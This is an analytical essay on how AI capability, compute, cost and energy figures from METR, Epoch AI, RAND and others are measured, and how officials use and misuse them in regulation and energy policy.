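In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, one forecaster publicly used the long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year to project a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Only a month or so later, the forecaster, who had since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts based on that trend already felt "much too conservative". By November the horizon was about a working week, twice the projection. The trend since 2023 would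 have given a much more accurate forecast, but using it in January meant betting that a recent speed-up would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold growth a year.

The recent slope is also harder to measure. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the series, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but says that noise hides it over shorter periods. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimated lengths for the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility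 that can't be tested with METR's public data.

A deeper objection is to Breeden's move from task lengths to "an already exponential increase in capability". Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for capability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Time horizons are less exposed to this problem than most scores, because minutes are a real unit and a doubling of task length has a clear meaning. But the inference from length to capability still fails. Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon could rise fifteen-fold, from 2 to 30 minutes, with only a small improvement in skill.

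The defence therefore works for some policies and fails for others. Breeden wants banks to be able to patch software faster and cope with attacks on several firms at once. For that, she needs to know that attackers' tools are improving within months, which any of METR's slopes supports. A regulator deciding whether an AI agent may make payments without a person's approval needs the success rate on payments, which no slope can provide. To estimate jobs at risk, officials would need AI's level of ability in each kind of work and the cost of putting AI to use, neither of which the software trend provides.

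## What do Epoch AI's compute and cost figures measure, and how have officials used them?

METR tests models itself, while Epoch AI mostly estimates figures that companies don't publish, using papers, news reports, company statements and the known speed of computer chips. Some of its results are simple arithmetic on published facts and others are educated guesses, but officials tend to quote both the same way.

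### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch copies the figure. When it doesn't, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, staff use one of two main methods. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch's own worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI:

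| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × time | 2,500 chip-days (216 million seconds) | OpenAI's blog post |
| Peak speed | 125 trillion FLOP a second | The chip's specifications, if OpenAI used 16-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 30% | Epoch's assumption |
| **Training compute** | **8.1 × 10^21 FLOP** | The three multiplied together |

OpenAI supplied only the first input and the type of chip. If the chips ran at 50% of peak speed, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

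The second method counts the operations directly. To train a language model, a computer runs each token (a word or piece of a word) forward through the network, then runs backward to work out how to adjust it. The forward run takes about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers in the model, and the backward run takes about twice as many. That gives a shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

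Epoch applies the longer version, layer by layer, to the model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The forward run takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, and the total is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 because it also counts about 60 million parameters that are only looked up, which takes almost no arithmetic. Epoch prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

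For some recent models neither method works, because the developer has disclosed almost nothing. Epoch may then estimate compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. Epoch warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance. The warning applies to regulators too, because those who base a rule on compute assume that compute predicts capability. They can't test that assumption with these estimates, since Epoch relied on it to produce them.

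Each entry in the database has a confidence grade, which stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | The true value is probably within | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | The developer published the figure, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | A medical model called MedBERT, whose unreported number format could change the answer 4-fold |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | GPT-4, for which Epoch relied on secondhand reports of the chips and training time |

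By these rules, the ImageGPT estimate is Confident if one accepts the assumption about 16-bit numbers and Likely otherwise. Either way, it is far firmer than the GPT-4 estimate, which matters much more to policy.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the database contained more than 3,700 models as of 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's current summary of findings estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. It lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A record that old probably reflects what companies disclose more than what they have trained, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

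The Council of Economic Advisers gave two figures for this growth, 4-fold a year and more than a billion-fold since 2012, that don't match. Growing 4-fold a year for 13 years comes to about 67 million-fold, while a billion-fold rise needs nearly 5-fold growth every year. Both figures are defensible, and they likely differ because the 4-fold rate is the slope of a line through many models, while the billion-fold figure compares a modest model from 2012 with the largest run of 2025.

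### What a training run costs

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 shows how it converts compute into cost. It put the training run at 246 million H100-hours, or hours of use of one Nvidia H100 chip. Renting the chips at roughly $2 an hour would cost $490 million. Epoch got the same figure by spreading the chips' purchase price over the time before they become outdated, assigning the run its share, and adding electricity. Electricity accounted for only about $25 million to $60 million at the prices Epoch assumed.

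Both methods start from the same 246 million hours, a figure Epoch based on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as "often vague". Their agreement supports the price per hour but can't reveal a mistake in the number of hours.

Peak chip speed provides a rough check on the hours. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's data on computing clusters, puts the peak speed of xAI's 200,000 chips at 2 × 10^20 FLOP a second, or 10^15 per chip. At that speed, 246 million chip-hours could produce at most 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's figure of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies a utilisation of about 56%, slightly above the typical range. The two estimates are roughly consistent, but the figures are too imprecise to distinguish $490 million from $400 million.

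The trend in costs comes from an older Epoch study. According to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, Epoch estimated costs for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of hardware and energy grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, as Pilz and colleagues report it. Because growth compounds, this interval implies a wide range of totals. Over eight years, costs would rise about 1,100-fold at the central rate, 256-fold at the low end and 5,000-fold at the high end. The Council rounds down to the bottom of the interval when it describes "almost a decade of annually doubling costs".

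A larger problem is that the Council describes these figures as the cost "to train (build) an AI model", when they cover only the final training run of the released model. Epoch AI leaves out the smaller experimental runs that developers use to prepare for it, and the hardware and energy costs don't include researchers' pay. It is hard to say how much this omits for most companies, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or a tenth, went on the final runs of released models.

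This estimate covers one company in one year, so it would be wrong to multiply every training cost by ten. A government estimating the cost of creating a leading AI company from scratch should expect it to be far more than $490 million per model. Governments worried about imitators should still expect them to spend less than the pioneers did, since, as Epoch points out, a competitor who learns what worked can skip much of the experimenting.

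Epoch has since moved towards figures for whole companies. *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It puts the growth in this spending at 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. These totals include the cost of both training models and running them for customers, so they don't update the 2.4-fold trend.

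### The price of reaching a given score

Epoch's third measure tracks the lowest price, per million tokens, that a customer can pay to use a model that does at least as well on a test as some earlier model did. Epoch AI looked at six tests over about three years. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the original GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch lists each model that set a new low price in between and fits an exponential trend, which falls 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices would give about 26-fold, so the estimate depends on how the trend is calculated.

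The Council reports that prices are falling by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, "depending on the model". This is wrong about what the rate depends on. The title of the article in its footnote is "LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks", and Epoch's text says that the rate varies with the "performance milestone", meaning a particular score on a particular test. Epoch's published data show how much this matters. The fitted prices for matching one model, the original GPT-4, imply these rates:

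| Test | Score to match | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | About 16-fold |
| HumanEval (short coding problems) | 67% | About 36-fold |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 33% | About 40-fold |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes between answers) | 1,186 points | About 77-fold |

How fast prices fall depends on the score to be matched as well as the test. The slowest falls, about 9-fold a year, are for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, in general knowledge and coding. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, and it is based on four models over seven months of 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, which Epoch converted to a yearly rate. The data do not include a 900-fold fall over a full year, and Epoch says it is less clear that the fastest falls will last.

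Most of the saving comes from switching to a different, cheaper model that does equally well on the test, though it may not do as well on a department's own work. An official who took "depending on the model" literally might instead expect the price of the model the department already uses to fall at least 9-fold by next year.

Outside researchers get lower numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses Epoch's own benchmark data and finds that prices for leading models fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. It also quotes a study that measured the cost of a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. That measure is closer to what a buyer pays, because some models use many more tokens than others to answer the same question. In 2026, Epoch's summary page still gives the range as 9-fold to 900-fold, correctly adding "depending on the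 milestone". A range this wide is a good reason not to quote any single rate, but it is not much use for planning.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule places duties on a model's developer. Lawmakers like them because developers can calculate training compute before they release a model, or even before they train it. The main ones are:

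| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 | A model that can also generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose |
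| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information, with more duties for the largest companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10^26 | Similar duties on large developers |

Neither the AI Act nor the American order mentions Epoch or gives any source for its threshold, so the texts don't support the common claim that Epoch's data determined the thresholds. The preamble to the AI Act says only that training compute is one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and it leaves the Commission to adjust the threshold later.

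The case that Epoch influenced officials is strongest for the 10^25 threshold. The Commission explained in a Q&A on the Act that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so whoever decided that the threshold captured it must have relied on an outside estimate. Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 was well known. But Epoch based it on secondhand reports that officials could also have read, so the match doesn't prove that they used Epoch's estimate.

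That estimate is also a weak basis for a legal threshold. Epoch grades it Speculative, so the 90% interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. GPT-4's training compute could have been below the European threshold or above the American one.

Order 14110 is harder still to trace to data. No model in Epoch's database had reached 10^26 when President Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first to do so. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order. The drafters could have learned from data on existing models that the order would cover only the next generation, but that data couldn't have given them a reason to choose 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25. The state laws also use 10^26, so they probably took it from the order.

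The Commission justifies its 10^23 FLOP threshold by model size. The AI Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose, and the guidelines take 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train one. By Epoch's approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. That is a very large amount of text for so small a model, so the threshold will miss many models with a billion parameters.

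Regulation may also have influenced Epoch's choice of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Epoch keeps a list of "large-scale" models above that level, which it describes as "used in some AI regulatory frameworks". It was tracking models above both 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP by May 2025, two months before the Commission published its guidelines, but the American order had already used 10^23 for biological models in 2023. Epoch's data probably helped people discuss the thresholds and judge them afterwards, but the claim that the data determined them lacks evidence.

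### Counting the models above each line

What Epoch's data can do is show how many models a threshold catches:

| Threshold | Epoch's count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324, of which 156 meet Epoch's test for "notable" models | May 2025 |
| 10^25 | More than 30, as Longterm Wiki relays it | June 2025 |
| 10^26 | The first in February 2025; Epoch's trend implied about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027 | Projected in May 2025 |

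The number of qualifying models grows quickly because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs get bigger. In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of these models or keep raising the thresholds, and its projections to 2030 strengthen that conclusion.

These figures are likely to be too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch can count only models that the public knows about, and some become public months after training ends. It also counts models built on the same base as one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the two share a single entry. Epoch notes that some policy frameworks may count each variant separately. California's law also adds the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original run, whereas Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column. A model just below 10^26 in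 Epoch's main column could therefore be above it under California law.

Epoch's estimates are too rough to decide whether a law applies to a particular model. Even those with its best grade can be off by a factor of three. Developers have exact records of their own training runs, and the Commission asks them in its guidelines for estimates that they believe are accurate to within 30%. It makes sense for regulators to get individual figures from developers and use Epoch's counts to see whether a threshold still covers the models they care about.

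The Council took its count from this list by way of Our World in Data. It credits the United States with 154 of the world's 331 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", but the note to the chart defines the group as systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so it is near the bottom of the list, which also includes GPT-4, trained with more than 60 times as much compute. The Council presented a minimum size as a typical size, so its readers can't tell that the 154 American systems include the largest models as well as many that were ordinary by 2024. The count also doesn't show which country has the larger models, since a country with fewer systems on the list could still have them.

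### Does the United States have 74% of the world's AI compute?

The Council uses Epoch's data to state that the United States had "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI" in May 2025. According to the note under the chart, the dataset represents "approximately 10 to 20 percent of global GPU cluster performance". (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) The Council therefore presents the US share of the clusters Epoch found as the US share of the world's capacity.

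The Council's wording follows Epoch AI's. Epoch AI opens the page the Council cites with the claim that the United States "contains about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance" and doesn't mention the coverage there. The Council did include that caveat in its note.

To build the dataset, Pilz and colleagues searched the web for reports of AI supercomputers, used a language model to pick out their names, added systems from existing lists, and looked up each one by hand. The final shares use 470 systems. This method finds the computers that owners talk about. Comparing the results with outside estimates of chip production and ownership, the researchers found very uneven coverage:

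| Chips or owner | Share that the dataset captured |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 20–37% |
| Google's own AI chips | Under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | About 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud business | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system can significantly change the overall distribution. In their data, China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%, but they can't tell whether the share actually changed this way or whether the pattern only reflects which systems they found.

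Even so, they argue that the distribution between countries is "broadly representative". Their main reason is that the dataset captures 10–20% of China's total AI computing power, as estimated by the market-research firm IDC, and about the same proportion of the world total. If the dataset captures the same proportion in every country, each country's share is accurate however small the sample is.

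Whether the dataset captures 10% or 20% of a country's computing power makes a large difference to the estimated American share. If it captures 20% of American computing power, 10% of Chinese, and 15% of everyone else's, the true American share would be about 63%. If it captures 10% of American and 20% of Chinese computing power instead, the share would be about 84%. The known gaps could bias the estimate either way, since the missing Google chips are probably mostly in the United States, while Chinese owners have reasons to hide chips that reached them in breach of export controls. The evidence supports a large American lead, with a share somewhere between 60% and 85%, but not a figure as exact as 74%.

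The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems in the dataset have nearly five times the speed of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly eight times in "H100-equivalents", which count the extra speed of chips that run faster on shorter 8-bit numbers. The share of clusters by country is a poor guide to who uses them, although the Council placed it in a section called "Adoption and Usage". Companies rent out much of this capacity over the internet, so a Chinese or European firm may be using a cluster in Virginia.

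Epoch AI now marks the dataset "deprecated" and sends readers to its database of individual data centres. It is therefore unlikely to update the 74% figure, so anyone quoting it in late 2026 is using a figure for the spring of 2025.

The nearest replacement is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the chips. It puts the share of the world's AI computing power held by five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on chip purchases, so it doesn't depend on owners announcing their clusters, though Epoch says it still misses some of the world's chips. The 71% neither confirms the older 74% figure nor shows a slight decline from it, because the older figure measured where the computing power was located, not who owned it. The five companies run data centres in many countries, so some of their 71% is outside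 the United States. Other American firms, such as xAI, own chips that aren't counted in the 71%, so the total American-owned share must be higher. Officials now have a better source than the Council did on how much of the world's AI compute American companies control, but not on how much of it is in the United States.

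## How do projections of limits to AI scaling enter energy and industrial policy?

The figures in the previous section describe existing models and computing clusters, but energy planners also need projections. A new transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years, while a large AI data centre can go from empty land to operation in under two. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, was an early projection. It examined whether developers could physically keep increasing training compute about fourfold each year, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It did not settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would need.

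### The four limits

Epoch estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

| Limit | Epoch's expectation for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
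| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay inside the computer | Chips and networks like today's | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that comes to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

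It then estimated how much power one company could get. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach about 90 GW in 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary data centres would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might put 26% of the AI share, or about 8 GW, into a single training run.

Epoch's estimate of 8 GW for the largest training run is only slightly above the 6 GW the run would need. It assumed that ordinary data centres would grow 8% a year, the low end of forecasts that ran up to 11%. At 11%, they would use about 69 GW, and the largest run would get only about 5.5 GW. Epoch's range of 2 to 45 GW allows for this sort of error. Epoch also assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts already forecast, although it thought AI companies could afford new plants.

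The main bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to that memory. Epoch expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its middle estimate would leave enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, after accounting for those used by rival companies and those needed to serve customers.

The data limit on AI scaling is higher than token counts alone suggest because training compute grows with the square of the data. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its training data together, so 30 times as much text goes into a model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times the compute. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. The indexed web has about 500 trillion, enough for about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch raised its estimate further by including images and video, at a guessed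 22 tokens for each image or second of video. The true figure could be from 2 to 290, which is one reason the range for data is so wide.

The delay inside the computer, which Epoch calls the "latency wall", exists because some work has to happen in order. Each batch of training text passes through the model's layers one after another, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer however many chips there are. Developers can put more text in each batch, but this eventually stops helping.

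Epoch concluded that power is the first limit on AI scaling and chips are the second. It also thought power might be easier to expand than chip supply, since the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

### What has happened since 2024

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch's model projected that the number of chips would grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.44-fold, for combined growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. That is well short of the 4-fold annual growth the study projected for the largest training runs, so developers must run their chips for longer or put a growing share of them into one run. Over four more years, the combined increase in running time and share of chips would have to be about 6.5-fold.

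Training runs are harder to judge because companies disclose little about them. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, was about nine months ahead of the trend. On that trend, the largest run would reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and no known run is that large. Transformer, an AI publication, reported Epoch's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the main stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the trend.

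Power and chips have both become scarce, and it is unclear which will limit AI scaling first. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its 2026 report, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises energy ministries, describes slow grid connections, a 70% jump in gas turbine orders in 2025, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. In Epoch's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) also calls grid connections a bottleneck but thinks US power supply will "probably" keep up, because energy is cheap compared with chips. Companies have got around the grid by burning gas on site, as xAI did to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

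Epoch AI has also given more weight to construction time. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the typical lead time for a cluster of 100,000 chips at one to two years, and that for Meta's Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 GW, at four to five. Companies must commit to the largest sites before they know whether the previous generation of models has paid off. The predicted slowdown hasn't shown up yet in the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

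### Why the totals for 2030 differ

Epoch's 2024 study estimated how much power developers could get. Most later projections estimate how much they would use if present trends continued, and their totals are much higher.

| Projection | Total for 2030 | Covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2024 | 30 GW | US, AI only | Data centres grow as utilities forecast |
| EPRI and Epoch, 2025 | Over 50 GW | US, AI only | Chip supply or spending keeps growing, and half of AI capacity is in the US |
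| Epoch, 2026 | 100 GW | US, AI only | Recent growth continues |
| RAND, 2025 | 327 GW | World, AI only | Chip supply keeps growing exponentially |
| IEA, 2026 | 950 terawatt-hours | World, all data centres | Bottlenecks slow growth |

The second row comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. It projects that the largest single training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch's *Power demands of frontier AI training* gives a range of 4 to 16 GW, but did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much. The forecast allows for power demand to grow faster than its past trend of 2.2-fold a year, mainly because Epoch expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before, which would leave developers less time to spread the work over.

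RAND's total is by far the highest. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter item about a report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, gives 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. On its website, RAND made the forecast conditional on continued exponential growth in chip supply, as TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reported. The newsletter's sentence about 327 GW omits that condition.

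One scenario in the EPRI paper uses the same growth rate as RAND, 70% a year, but reaches only 140 GW worldwide. RAND's projected rise from 68 GW to 327 GW is also about 69% a year, so the whole gap opens before 2027. Most of the gap comes from 2025. RAND estimated capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of that year and had it nearly doubling within twelve months. EPRI and Epoch used 10 GW for 2025 and expected a lag before new investment produced working data centres. So far RAND looks closer. Ostrovsky compares AI's power use in mid-2026 with New York state's peak, which is roughly 30 GW, while 70% growth from EPRI's base gives 17 GW for 2026.

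EPRI's US total depends just as much on its assumption that the United States has half of the world's AI capacity. The paper also cites the 75% share that Pilz and colleagues found, which would raise the total from 50 GW to 75 GW. In one passage, it gives current US capacity as 10 GW, which is its figure for the whole world.

The IEA's figure has to be converted before it can be compared with RAND's, because the IEA projects energy used over a year, in terawatt-hours, and RAND projects capacity, in gigawatts. Data centres that use 950 terawatt-hours in a year draw about 108 GW on average. At the 70% utilisation that EPRI assumes, RAND's 327 GW would use about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year. RAND therefore projects more than twice as much electricity for AI alone as the IEA does for all the world's data centres.

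EPRI and Epoch are somewhat reassured that several methods give "broadly similar results", but these methods share inputs. RAND took its 70% from Epoch's 2024 chip estimates. Epoch based its 15% growth figure for US data centres partly on an earlier EPRI scenario, and the 2025 paper then lists Epoch's 15% and EPRI's 15% as separate approaches. Pilz, the first author of the RAND report, also led the study of AI supercomputers, in which Pilz and colleagues note that their 9 GW estimate for the leading system in 2030 matches RAND's.

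### Proposed, under construction and in use

Projections from trends concern computers that someone might run. Many of the largest figures in energy debates instead come from lists of proposals, few of which are certain to go ahead.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed | About 100 GW of planned data centres in Texas; 50 GW in the UK |
| Started | About a fifth of US projects to power data centres with on-site gas |
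| Built | About 40 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2024 |
| Drawn on average | About 20 GW by those same US data centres |

The Texas figure comes from *AI for AI* (2026), a study of power supply for data centres, which also reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, forecast 33 GW of new demand by 2031 from AI and cryptocurrency mining. The plans are three times that forecast and exceed the grid's record peak of 91 GW. In the UK, the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

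Developers have good reasons to propose more than they will build. They can apply in several places and go ahead where they get connected first. The consultancy London Economics (2025) concluded that US developers were requesting more connections than they planned to use. Finished sites also draw less than their rated capacity. The IEA notes that developers often request an oversized grid connection and fill the building with servers gradually. If only a fifth of the UK's 50 GW went ahead and those sites drew half their capacity, average demand would be 5 GW. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the proportions come from the United States, but it shows how demand can be overstated tenfold even when every number is correct.

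London Economics went further and argued that US grid operators' forecasts were not credible because chip makers could not supply enough chips. According to CIO Dive, it assumed that chip manufacturing capacity could grow by up to 10.7% a year, enough for 63 GW of new data-centre demand worldwide by 2030. This is a weak test because AI chip production can grow much faster than total capacity by displacing other products. Epoch estimated in 2024 that AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, and AI chip production has since grown in this way.

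Satellite images can help officials tell how far a project has progressed. Epoch's data-centre database, which relies on them, covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The IEA also used satellite images, and found that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. Its slides for *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also separate US projects "under active development" from those "proposed". A utility that plans from its connection queue could use such data to check which applicants have broken ground.

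The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that overestimating demand leads to overinvestment that customers pay for, while underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts. Ostrovsky describes a possible example of overestimation. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts more than actual use. Prices in Texas, which depend less on forecasts, rose much less despite heavy data-centre demand.

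### Who uses the projections, and for what

Epoch's and RAND's projections mostly reach energy policy through think tanks, which turn them into requests for faster permits or more factories. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues from the growth in training compute that the United States must be able to build 5 GW clusters within five years. It recommends generating power on site because new transmission lines take a long time to build. Its headline claim is that AI data centres could need more than 130 GW of additional power worldwide by 2030, while US generation is forecast to grow by only 30 GW. But this compares global demand with US supply, and the institute's lowest estimate of demand is about 18 GW, or 60% of the forecast growth in US generation.

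The best example in industrial policy is *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It uses a range of 30 to 100 percent for growth in chip supply, which is exactly Epoch's 2024 range, but credits it only to "estimates". In its high-growth scenario, new US data-centre demand exceeds 80 GW. CSIS admits that the top of the range assumes "frictionless scaling" at every stage of chip production, and it cites the risk of friction to argue for more chip manufacturing and packaging in the United States.

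RAND has since turned from how much power AI might need to how much the United States can deliver. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) examines which obstacles, such as permits, grid connections and transmission, federal officials could realistically remove by 2030. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) offers a framework for choosing where to build data centers. I think this work is more useful to an energy department than the 327 GW projection because it concerns decisions the department can make.

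Public bodies mostly have other sources for their most expensive decisions. The US Energy Department's series on data-centre electricity comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) used input data from the commercial firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. The IEA uses its own projections to advise governments, including on reforms to connection queues and permitting. It reports that the 17% growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025 was in line with its projection, a record that neither RAND nor Epoch can match yet for total demand. It also wants technology companies to disclose more. The EU already requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use.

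When staff at international organizations and central banks use the outside figures, they use them as background or as inputs to their own estimates. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats RAND's 68 GW and 327 GW. A Bank of Canada staff working paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), combines electricity projections with Epoch's data on chips and clusters to estimate how much the United States spends on AI computing, and finds that this spending grew 145% in 2024. Korinek and McKelvey count agreement with an estimate based on Epoch's chip sales data as informal validation, but that estimate shows growth of 291% worldwide for the same year. The gap may come from the difference between American and global coverage, but both the original estimate and the check rely on Epoch.

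### The energy used by a chatbot query

For years, the best-known figure on AI and energy was that one ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. EPRI helped spread this figure among power companies. VentureBeat's *How AI's energy hunger upends its procurement strategy* reported that EPRI's 2024 paper on data centres gave 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query and 0.3 for a search.

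Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (February 2025) estimated that a typical query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the 2023 figure. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) explains most of the difference. The 2023 figure assumed older chips and a large, inefficient model, and did not account for commercial services processing many users' requests together. It was also meant to answer a different question, how much power ChatGPT's whole infrastructure might be using.

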